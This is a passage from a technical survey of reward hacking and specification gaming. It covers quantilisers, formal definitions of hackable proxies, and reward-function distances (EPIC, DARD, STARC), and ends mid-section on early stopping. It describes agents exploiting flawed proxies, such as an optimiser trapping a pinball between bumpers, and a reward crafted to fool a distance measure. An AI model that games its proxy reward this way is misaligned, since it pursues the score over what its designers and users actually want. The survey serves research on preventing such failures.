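The guarantee depends on the random draw. An agent that always took one particular good plan would in fact get a true utility of 1, but someone who knew only that the average overestimate was 0.012 could not rule out that this plan was overrated by 12. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the problem is worse when plans vary continuously, because every plan then has probability zero under Q and an agent that settles on one plan has no guarantee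 at all. This includes agents that pick the plan with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour.

### Choosing the fraction

Here is the running example for several values of q:

| q | Plans kept | Expected V | Limit on expected overestimate (0.012/q) | Expected true utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.18 |
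| 0.1 | 100 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | −0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 12 | −10 |

At every q in this example, true utility equals the minimum the theorem guarantees (apart from rounding), because the plans the agent keeps always include the only overrated one.

Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 is worthwhile, because expected V rises by 0.91 while the limit on the overestimate rises by only 0.108. Lowering q further to 0.01 raises expected V by another 0.09 and the limit by another 1.08. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, but also increases the risk until the system fails, possibly suddenly. An operator who watched only V would see it improve with each row of the table.

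If the designers know k, they can avoid this. They can compute expected V for any q without knowing U, subtract k/q and choose the q with the highest result. The best choice is q = 0.1 for any k between 0.001 and 0.101, so a rough idea of k is enough here. If k is above 0.101, as it would be with an exploit worth −100 (k = 0.102), every guarantee is negative and the agent should do nothing.

The weak point is that k is hard to learn, because a few rare plans can dominate the average. The designers would have to assess 950 different randomly drawn plans to have a 95% chance of finding the exploit. Experience might be better evidence. If people have followed plans from Q for years without disaster, the expected harm of ordinary behaviour is probably tolerable, and a moderate multiple of it may be too.

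### Quantilisers and limited output

A quantiliser is a bounded agent by design. One argument links it closely to another bounded agent, an optimiser that can output only n bits. This optimiser has $2^n$ possible messages, each specifying a plan, and it sends the one whose plan scores highest on V.

Suppose the reference distribution favours plans with short descriptions, so that each plan with an n-bit description has a probability of at least $2^{-(n+b)}$, where b is a fixed overhead. If q equals $2^{-(n+b)}$, the optimiser's chosen plan alone is enough to fill the top fraction, so the quantiliser keeps only that plan and others that score at least as well. The quantiliser therefore does at least as well on V as the optimiser.

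A rough converse also holds. An optimiser with slightly more than n bits can reach the same top fraction as a quantiliser with $q = 2^{-n}$. In a pseudo-random list of plans drawn from Q, the chance that none of the first $7 \times 2^n$ plans falls in the top $2^{-n}$ is below 0.1%. Giving such a plan's position on the list takes about n + 3 bits, plus a fixed number to describe the list. By this measure, q = 0.1 corresponds to about 3.3 bits of selection, and full maximisation over the 1,000 plans in the running example to about 10.

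The equivalence between quantilising and limiting the number of bits concerns scores on V, and it depends on the reference distribution Q matching the code in which the optimiser writes its messages. The safety of both methods therefore depends on what Q and the code treat as ordinary. A short message can do great harm if it contains, say, a compact program for a dangerous machine, and a quantiliser is unsafe for the same reason if every short program counts as an ordinary plan. If Q instead describes what people do in an office, dangerous programs are extremely rare under Q, and an equivalent code would need very long messages to specify them.

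### Tasks with many steps

A sequence of cautious choices need not be cautious as a whole. Suppose an agent plays two games. In each game, it names a number from 0 to 1 and receives that number as its score. Under the reference distribution, all numbers are equally likely, and q is 1/8.

If the agent quantilises the two games together, it picks from the pairs of numbers that add up to at least 1.5. These make up 1/8 of all pairs, so the expected harm is at most 8 times the ordinary level. If it quantilises each game separately, both numbers are always above 0.875. Only 1/64 of all pairs are like this, so if all the harm comes from them, the expected harm is 64 times the ordinary level. This factor grows exponentially with the number of games.

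The factor stays at 1/q if the harm from separate steps adds up, but that assumption can fail badly. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as its reference distribution. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin flip, yet the agent can write any program it likes. Adding up the harm minute by minute would wrongly limit the total to twice the harm expected from coin flips.

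*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an early paper on quantilising in sequential tasks, analyses agents that may observe a false reward. Its agent must be given a threshold, and the paper leaves open when an agent could set its own.

Vanessa Kosoy's extension covers any finite Markov decision process, provided that the hidden costs depend on the state and add up over time. Let σ be the base policy, and let η be the average hidden cost per step under σ, with later steps discounted. Write $\mu_\pi(s)$ for policy π's total occupancy of state s. In the worst case, all the hidden cost lies in the state that π visits most heavily relative to σ, so the guaranteed value of π is

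$$J(\pi, R_V) - \eta\,\max_s \frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_\sigma(s)}.$$

A *quantilal policy* maximises this guarantee. Suppose the base policy σ spends 1% of its time in a server room and a new policy π spends 30% there. The ratio is 30, so with η = 0.01 the new policy must earn at least 0.3 more per step to compensate. If π ever enters a state that σ never visits, it has no guarantee. In a one-step task, the quantilal policy is an ordinary quantiliser, and η determines the best q. In longer tasks, it usually can't be described as a top fraction, because the agent can't reach every distribution over states. For example, it may have to cross the hallway before it can spend time in the kitchen.

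Kosoy proves that some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, as in ordinary optimisation. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) shows how to find one with a linear program, a standard type of problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the guarantee itself and the occupancy of each state–action pair. The constraints do three things:

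- They make the occupancies consistent with the transition probabilities.
- They set the occupancy to zero wherever the base policy never goes.
- They hold the guarantee, for each remaining state, to at most the expected reward minus η times that state's ratio.

Maximising the guarantee gives the occupancies. The probability of an action in a state is then its share of that state's total occupancy.

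Quantilising takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, so it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But the size of the problem includes the number of states, which is enormous for most realistic tasks. The method also requires knowing in advance the transition probabilities and how often the base policy visits each state. It does not handle the trading agent, whose harm depends on the whole record of trades. Including that record in the state would double the number of states every minute.

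### When the top fraction is mostly bad

Quantilising fails if too many of the top-ranked plans are harmful. Suppose the running example had 10 exploits and 90 good plans. At q = 0.1 the agent would get −0.1 on average, worse than the −0.01 from drawing at random, and no q would give a positive average. The theorem still holds, since the average overestimate is now 0.12 and the guarantee at q = 0.1 is 1.1 − 1.2 = −0.1. In an extreme case, the only way to score well on V is to do something harmful. Such a V is a terrible proxy, but examining V alone would not reveal this.

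A badly chosen q can also make a usable proxy give bad results. In the original example, q = 0.5 includes 400 ordinary plans that achieve nothing, while q = 0.001 leaves only the exploit. One alternative is to choose among all plans whose V is within, say, 10% of the maximum. This excludes mediocre plans but is more likely to leave only bad ones. In that example, only the exploit scores above 1.8.

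This alternative works better if the designers cap V at a level they know safe plans can reach. With V capped at 1, the exploit ties with the 99 good plans, and choosing uniformly at random among all 100 gives an expected true utility of 0.89. In practice, designers could do something similar by asking for one paperclip, giving no credit for more, and making steel, simple machinery and a robot arm available. They could then be fairly confident that some safe plan would score close to the maximum, and if one does, many similar plans probably do too. That confidence depends on human foresight, which is more reliable for paperclips than for harder tasks.

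Skipping the highest-scoring plan, which is the exploit, would raise the agent's true utility but lower its guarantee. An agent that drew from the next 100 plans would have 99 good plans and one ordinary one to draw from, for an average true utility of 0.99 instead of 0.89. But someone who knew only the average overestimate would have to allow for one of the 99 good plans being overrated by 12, which gives a guarantee of 0.99 − 0.12 = 0.87. The guarantee is lower because moving down the ranking lowers V without reducing the worst-case overestimate.

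Cutting off the top therefore requires knowing more about where the errors lie. If the limit on V's error loosens as V rises, the best rule can be to leave out the highest-scoring plans. If the designers know the distributions of both the true utility and the error, they can calculate the best percentile and always take the plan at that point, with no random draw. Small mistakes in those distributions, especially in that of the true utility, can change the result considerably. Still, the worst-case assumption behind quantilisers is harsh, because it treats the errors as if an opponent had placed them, and many real errors are probably more predictable than that.

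### Finding a safe reference distribution

All of the protection comes from Q, and a natural choice for Q is human behaviour. But a very good model of one person might predict that person's next action with near certainty, which would leave the quantiliser almost nothing to choose from. A poor model would offer more variety, but some of it would come from the model's own mistakes. Training a model on many people's solutions avoids the first problem, but it doesn't ensure that the model's unusual outputs are safe.

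A good reference distribution Q also answers an old objection to satisficing, that an agent with a modest target might reach it by building a maximiser. MIRI replies that a quantiliser avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under Q. For instance, if people would build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 100,000. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep its own algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. The same cap applies to these actions, but it only helps if Q gives them sensible probabilities. A Q based on human behaviour might not, since people have no quantilising algorithm to remove.

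The simplest way to build a quantiliser is to draw plans from a model of Q, score them with V and pick at random from the best. Each usable plan takes about 100 draws to find at q = 0.01 and about a billion at q = 10⁻⁹, so strong selection would need a directed search. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn suggests sampling from a generative model (a system that produces new examples resembling its training data) conditioned on a good outcome, but doubts that quantilising adds much. In a newsletter discussion hosted by Forethought, a research organisation, one participant calls training a quantiliser an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a forum topic page, describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The cap on P/Q is nevertheless a useful model for methods that developers can train directly, such as Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared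 penalty.

### When imitation or full optimisation is better

The guarantee above assumes a limit on the average *overestimate*. Designers may know something weaker, such as that V is not much too high on balance. Carey analyses this case, in which the average of U − V over human demonstrations is at least −k. An underestimate on one plan can now hide an overestimate on another, and the best strategy depends on what else the designers know:

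| What is known about U − V at each plan | Strategy with the best guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| It never exceeds some limit m | Quantilising |
| It never falls below some limit −m | Full optimisation or imitation |
| Nothing | Imitation |

In the first case, V may overrate a plan by any amount but underrates none by more than m. The quantiliser's guarantee is

$$E_P[V] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,m.$$

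The last term can be large. If V might underrate plans by up to 0.1 in the running example, the guarantee at q = 0.1 falls from 0.89 to −0.01.

In the second case, V overrates no plan by more than m, so full optimisation guarantees the highest V minus m. Imitation guarantees the average V under Q minus k. One of these guarantees is always better than a quantiliser's, because V can overrate a quantiliser's plans by the full m even when those plans don't have the highest V.

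If the hidden harms and benefits of actions have no limit, any departure from the demonstrations could be disastrous. Suppose the agent takes one action more often than people do and another less often. The first might have an enormous hidden harm and the second an enormous hidden benefit, which cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the agent's behaviour.

This could happen in practice if everyday actions have large, unpredictable consequences. Suppose half of all ordinary plans turn out 100 units better than V indicates and half turn out 100 units worse. V is right on average, but the average overestimate is 50 if underestimates count as zero, and the tenth of plans that V ranks highest could all be ones that turn out worse than it indicates. Designers can avoid this problem by limiting the average overestimate separately, since underestimates then don't matter. But to do so they would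 need to know more than that ordinary behaviour works out acceptably overall.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward and stay upright. The proxy rewards leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over.
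- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score. The optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely, which the designers did not want.

The quantilisers learned by copying the human recordings that scored best on the proxy. They beat the optimiser on all three tasks, even though the theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. In Hopper, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger fractions did not. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, so the abstract's claim that quantilising "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too generous. Part of the reason may be that the theorem applies to exact draws from a known distribution, which Carey's agents only approximated. A smaller q also left them fewer recordings to learn from, with about 38 of the 3,835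 in Hopper and about 4 of the 380 in Video Pinball at q = 0.01.

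## Distances that ignore harmless differences between reward functions

An error limit and an average error both depend on the difference between U and V, so rescaling V changes them even though a maximiser would make the same choices. Another approach compares only the order in which U and V rank policies.

### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

At its strictest, this approach demands that V never rank two policies in the opposite order to U. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the demand precise. Write $J_U(\pi)$ and $J_V(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and the proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains a pair, π and π′, with

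$$J_U(\pi) > J_U(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_V(\pi) < J_V(\pi'),$$

and *unhackable* if it contains no such pair. Ties do not count, so V may give two policies equal scores when U does not.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is also unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen were worth 3 instead, that proxy would be hackable, because it would rank cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone. Leaving out details is safe here only if the omitted details together matter no more than any one detail that remains.

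In these cases the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it may act at random, even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen fails. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both U and V, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 on U and 0 on V.

The same holds in every finite Markov decision process. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, a proxy V is unhackable only if it ranks policies as U does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a return is an average of rewards weighted by the occupancy measure. So in the space of occupancy measures, each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small steps raise one return and lower the other, and an agent that can freely adjust its action probabilities can take such a step. Considering only policies nearly optimal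 for V does not help, because that set also leaves room for small steps in every direction.

On a finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy can differ from U. Turning U's direction gradually until two policies are about to change places produces such a proxy, because at that moment the two tie and no pair has yet reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the 2022 proof used without stating, which is that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. A list of two policies always breaks this condition. If U ranks one above the other, any proxy that separates them either agrees with U or reverses it. The 2026 paper also covers agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of how the world responds. On large policy sets, a wrong model also reverses some pair unless it leaves the whole ranking intact or gives every policy the same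 value. Even on a finite list, there is no general guarantee that a harmless wrong model exists.

These results don't measure how much true utility is lost when V reverses U's ranking of two policies. Suppose the exploit in the running example had a U of 1.9 and a V of 2. A policy that takes the exploit 51% of the time and an ordinary plan otherwise scores 1.02 on V and 0.97 on U, while a policy that always takes a good plan scores 1 on both. V ranks the first policy higher, so U and V are a hackable pair, but the loss in U is only 0.03, and an agent that fully maximises V still picks the best plan.

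Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts complex behaviour with low V and high U as evidence of hacking, although a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They suggest ignoring reversals where the loss is less than some ε. They also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that people should validate the resulting policy before deploying it. I agree with this advice, but the theorem gives it little support, because it classes a very slightly inaccurate proxy as hackable along with a terrible one.

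### Changes that leave the ranking alone

A more useful measure would be zero when two rewards rank all policies the same way and grow as the rankings diverge. In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues start from the result that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one reward into the other.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like paying the robot in cents instead of dollars.

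*Potential shaping* gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Take the robot in the hallway again, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for every step it begins in the kitchen. Give the kitchen a potential of 5 and the hallway 0. The robot now gets an extra 4.5 for walking into the kitchen, loses 5 for walking out, and loses 0.5 for every step it stays there. If it walks in and stays, the later losses add up to 4.5 after discounting. If it walks in and straight out again, it loses 5 one step later, which also comes to 4.5. The extras cancel on every route. In general, shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, minus the average potential of the starting state.

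The deductions are essential because, with only the 4.5 bonus, a robot that walked in and out of the kitchen forever would collect 28.4, while one that stayed there would collect 13.5. Under the original reward, walking in and out earns 4.7 and staying earns 9. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which all states have the same potential.

*Redistribution over next states* changes the reward for each outcome of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. Suppose a robot can press a light switch that works half the time. One reward function gives 2 if the light comes on and 0 if it doesn't, and another gives 1 for pressing the switch either way. Both average 1 per press. With a switch that works 90% of the time, the averages become 1.8 and 1, which can change how pressing it compares with the robot's other options. So redistribution is harmless only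 for particular transition probabilities, while scaling and shaping are harmless in any environment. In the extreme case of an impossible transition, the reward can take any value without affecting any policy's return.

### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, in 2020 as a way to compare rewards without training an agent on them. It begins by putting each reward in a standard form that removes shaping:

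$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and $A$ is a randomly drawn action. To see why shaping disappears, let $m$ be the average potential. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term. It adds $\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')$, $\Phi(s) - \gamma m$ and $\gamma m - \gamma^2 m$ to the other three, and everything cancels. With both rooms equally likely, the hallway robot's two rewards come out like this:

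| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the hallway | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Hallway to kitchen | 0 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Kitchen to hallway | 1 | −4 | −0.45 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Before the conversion, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.66, although they rank all policies identically.

The remaining steps are to remove the scale and measure the difference. EPIC does both at once with the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms:

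$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The correlation is computed over a *coverage distribution*, a chosen distribution over transitions that has much the same role as Q in quantilisers.

If $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are optimal for the true reward and the proxy, the distance limits the regret:

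$$J_U(\pi_U) - J_U(\pi_V) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_U\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_U, R_V).$$

$\lVert R_U\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that neither optimal policy, at any time step, makes any transition more than K times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. A quantiliser limits the corresponding factor to 1/q by design, but K has no such limit, because an optimal policy may go straight to a transition that is rare under the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions.

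The constant can be huge even for a small problem. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, K can reach 4,096. If $\lVert R_U\rVert_2$ is 1, the constant is then about 1.3 million, so a distance of 0.001 guarantees only that regret is at most about 1,300. Regret is already at most 40 if no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value.

The distance can still be useful in practice. In one experiment, a simulated point had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Two learned rewards at EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward (measured on random behaviour) produced agents with returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced returns of −27 and −31. The pattern held when the experimenters moved the wall and trained new agents on the same rewards. Errors in a learned reward can go unnoticed if testers only observe a trained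 agent. If the true order of three destinations is A, B, C and the learned order is A, C, B, the agent goes to A under either order, and the error shows only when A is blocked and the agent goes to C instead of B.

The experimenters also built a reward called Mirage to fool the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Ordinary behaviour rarely reaches that spot, as with the exploit in the running example. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the coverage distribution came from random behaviour and 0.00005 when it came from an expert's. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30. The experimenters, who knew where the spot was, raised the distance to 0.40 by mixing random and expert behaviour, because the mixture often got round the maze's wall and then wandered.

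### DARD

Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, its standard form depends on rewards for transitions that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has seen no data on such transitions, so its values there are more or less arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, to avoid this. It keeps EPIC's correlation step but changes the standard form to

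$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\bigr],$$

where $S'$ is now a state that the agent could actually reach from $s$, and $S''$ one that it could reach from $s'$. This requires a model of the transitions, which may itself be learned.

In a task with bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues tested a reward that was correct on every possible move and random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0 by DARD and 0.64 by EPIC. In a robot-arm task, two learned rewards gave average returns of 82 and 33. On transitions from random behaviour, DARD placed the better one closer to the true reward, at 0.050 against 0.064. EPIC placed it farther away, at 0.18 against 0.17. The DARD gap is small for such a large difference in return, and these figures are averages of five runs.

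DARD does badly where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and gets a smooth reward for approaching its goal. The standard form then subtracts most of the signal and leaves the noise. Wulfe and colleagues also give no regret bound. The last term in the formula can still involve impossible transitions, because $S''$ is reachable from $s'$ but perhaps not from $S'$.

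### STARC

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a whole family of distances with the same three steps:

1. Put each reward in a standard form with a linear function that removes both potential shaping and redistribution over next states, and nothing else.
2. Divide the result by its size, according to some norm. (If the result is zero everywhere, leave it.)
3. Measure how far apart the two results are, with a norm or something equivalent to one.

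Skalse and colleagues mostly use a standard form that they call value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. Pick any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total discounted reward it expects from state $s$ onwards. Then

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\bigl[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr],$$

where $S'$ follows the environment's transition probabilities. Averaging over $S'$ removes redistribution, and the value function acts as a potential that cancels any shaping. For the hallway robot under a random policy, $V^\pi$ is 4.5 in the hallway and 5.5 in the kitchen, and the formula gives the same four numbers as EPIC did. The two forms differ once some moves are impossible or have uncertain outcomes.

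A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. Up to constant factors, every STARC distance equals the angle between the two rewards after removing the parts that add the same amount to every policy's return.

### Soundness and completeness

A distance $d$ is *sound* if a small value guarantees a small loss. More exactly, there must be a constant C such that, for all pairs of rewards and all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with $J_V(\pi_2) \ge J_V(\pi_1)$,

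$$J_U(\pi_1) - J_U(\pi_2) \le C\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_U(\pi) - \min_\pi J_U(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R_U,R_V).$$

$\pi_1$ can be the agent's current policy, whatever it is, and $\pi_2$ can be any policy that scores at least as well on V. Unlike EPIC's original bound, the guarantee therefore also covers an agent that stops partway through optimising V. The loss is measured as a fraction of the attainable range, from the worst policy to the best.

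A distance is *complete* if a large value guarantees that a large loss is possible. For some positive constant L, there must always be two policies with $J_V(\pi_2) \ge J_V(\pi_1)$ and

$$J_U(\pi_1) - J_U(\pi_2) \ge L\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_U(\pi) - \min_\pi J_U(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R_U,R_V).$$

Completeness also requires the distance to be zero if neither reward distinguishes between any policies. Without completeness, a distance could be large even for a good proxy.

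Every STARC distance is sound, by an argument similar to the one for the 2ε bound. If two standardised rewards are close, each policy's returns under them are close too, so the loss is at most twice the largest gap between those returns. Undoing the normalisation turns this bound into a share of the range of attainable returns.

Every STARC distance is also complete because the set of possible occupancy measures contains a small ball, the same property that makes imperfect proxies hackable. If U and V have different directions, V is constant along some line across the ball while U changes. The ends of that line correspond to two policies with the same return under V, and the difference between their true returns grows with the angle between U and V.

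These two properties leave little freedom. Let $w$ be the worst loss as a share of the attainable range, and take two distances that are both sound and complete. Then

$$L_1 d_1 \le w \le C_2 d_2,$$

so $d_1$ is at most $C_2/L_1$ times $d_2$, and the same argument works the other way round. Any such distance therefore equals a STARC distance up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues call this essentially a complete answer to how one should measure the distance between rewards.

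I think that overstates it, because the constants matter and depend on the environment. We can treat the running example as a one-state task. If we subtract the mean from U and V, divide each by its $L_2$ norm and take the $L_2$ distance between them, we get a STARC distance of 0.97. If we enlarge the example to a million plans, with 99,000 good ones and still only one exploit, the distance falls to 0.04, but a maximiser of V still picks the exploit and loses the whole attainable range. C must therefore be at least 25 for the larger problem, and it grows roughly with the square root of the number of plans.

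EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Suppose U and V are exact opposites on everything a robot can do, but both give a reward of a million for walking through a solid wall. Their correlation is almost 1, so the EPIC distance is almost 0, yet a maximiser of V gets the worst possible true return. EPIC's own bound on the loss still holds, because it is proportional to $\lVert R_U\rVert_2$, which the million also inflates. Much of that norm may come from rewards the robot can never get.

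EPIC can fail completeness. Suppose one reward function gives 1 if a certain action in one room leaves the robot there and 0.1 if it moves the robot next door. Another swaps the two values, and both give zero for everything else. Whatever the transition probabilities, both give a positive expected reward for taking that action in that room, or both give zero if it always leads somewhere else. They therefore rank all policies alike, but their EPIC distance is above zero. DARD can also fail completeness, in an environment where two reward functions agree on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones.

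This is partly because EPIC ignores the transition probabilities so that its results carry over to new environments. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* points out that no distance between rewards can guarantee a loss in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well and no proxy can cause regret.

### How well the distances track regret

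Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of comparing rewards in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They generated 49,152 pairs of rewards, many of them deliberately close together. For each pair, they found the optimal policy for each reward, measured its loss under the other reward as a share of the attainable range, and averaged the two losses. The table shows how strongly some of the distances correlated with this average loss, or regret. Each row is a standard form, and each column is the norm used for both normalising and comparing.

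| Standard form | $L_2$ norm | $L_1$ norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The $L_2$ column contains EPIC and DARD as originally defined. VAL clearly does better, though changing the norm gives the other two about half of the improvement. Normalising matters most. Without it, VAL's correlation under the $L_2$ norm drops to 0.146, as expected, since the experiment multiplied many of the rewards by random factors. The best score, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that removes shaping but not redistribution, which is not a STARC distance. It used the plain $L_1$ norm for normalising and an $L_1$ norm that gives likely transitions more weight for comparing. The STARC distances, which the theory treats as equivalent, ranged from 0.707 to 0.873.

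The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. For continuous tasks one can estimate the distance from samples, and Skalse and colleagues tried this with the Reacher robot arm:

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
| --- | --- |
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign flipped | 1.71 |

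The estimates are in the right order, but the first should be 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute this error to sampling noise, which they expect to push estimates up. But the last estimate is too low, since the true distance is 2, so noise probably pulls every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between two unrelated rewards. The estimates can be used to rank candidate proxies, but they are too inaccurate to use in a regret bound, because even a perfect proxy gets an estimate of 0.9.

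### Limits in practice

All of these distances need data that may be hard to get. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider a 10-by-10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, of which an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC's averages need rewards for the other transitions too, and those rewards may not exist. DARD is also sensitive to missing transitions. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averaging terms to the standard form to handle incomplete samples. They report that it works better than earlier distances for identifying when two rewards come from the same agent's behaviour. They rule out STARC for large problems because it requires a value function, which can take about as much computation as the training that such distances are meant to avoid.

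A deeper difficulty is that computing these distances requires knowing U. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for cases where a dataset already contains the true rewards. EPIC's inventors accept that this is rare outside benchmarks and suggest two ways around it. If U is available but hard to consult, one can build a stand-in within ε of it and measure proxies against that. Any proxy's distance from U is then at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in. If U is unavailable, one can train several reward models by different methods and trust the largest group that agree. Like pessimistic scoring, this fails if the models share their raters' mistakes.

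Researchers now also apply EPIC to rewards that language models write. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the language model revises the code. Later rounds of revision bring smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjust the weights of existing terms and rarely change the reward's structure. The researchers cite an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence of this.

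The reference rewards that stood in for U in this work were imperfect. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards could earn a similar reward. A learned reward at distance zero from that reference would have had the same fault.

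Soundness and completeness concern the worst pair among all policies, including ones that no training process would find. A proxy can therefore be far from U because it assigns the wrong value to behaviour that its agent would never show. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker notion of regret might allow more permissive distances, but this would require some assumption about which policies the agent is likely to reach.

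## The angle between two reward functions, and stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues study the policies an agent passes through as it optimises V harder, rather than comparing all policies. They explain why true reward often rises and then falls along the way, and derive a rule for stopping before it falls.

### Policies as points in a solid

Suppose a robot starts each morning in either the kitchen or the hall, with equal probability, and takes one action there. In the kitchen it can clean or do nothing, and in the hall it can polish the floor or do nothing. Cleaning is worth 3 to the owner. Polishing is worth −1 because it scratches the floor, but V assigns it +1. U and V agree on everything else.

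This task has two states and two actions in each, so the occupancy measure consists of four numbers. The two numbers for each room must add up to a half, so all four are determined by how often the agent cleans in the kitchen and how often it polishes in the hall. We can therefore draw every policy as a point in a square, with more polishing to the right and more cleaning towards the top. The four corners are the deterministic policies, under which the agent always takes the same action in a given room.

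Larger tasks work the same way. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces and |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, for |S| states and |A| actions. Its corners are deterministic policies. Each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest. Optimising V means moving in V's direction until reaching a face, where the probability of some action is zero and cannot go lower.

The *projected angle* θ is the angle between the directions of U and V inside the solid:

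$$\cos\theta = \frac{M R_U \cdot M R_V}{\lVert M R_U\rVert\,\lVert M R_V\rVert}.$$

The projection M removes any part of a reward that adds the same total to every policy's return, which makes the angle equivalent to one of the STARC distances. In the robot's square, V points one unit right for every three up, and U points one unit left for every three up. The cosine of the angle between them is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, so the angle is about 37 degrees.

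### Why true reward rises and then falls

Let the robot start in the middle of the square, choosing each action half the time, and always move in the direction that raises V fastest:

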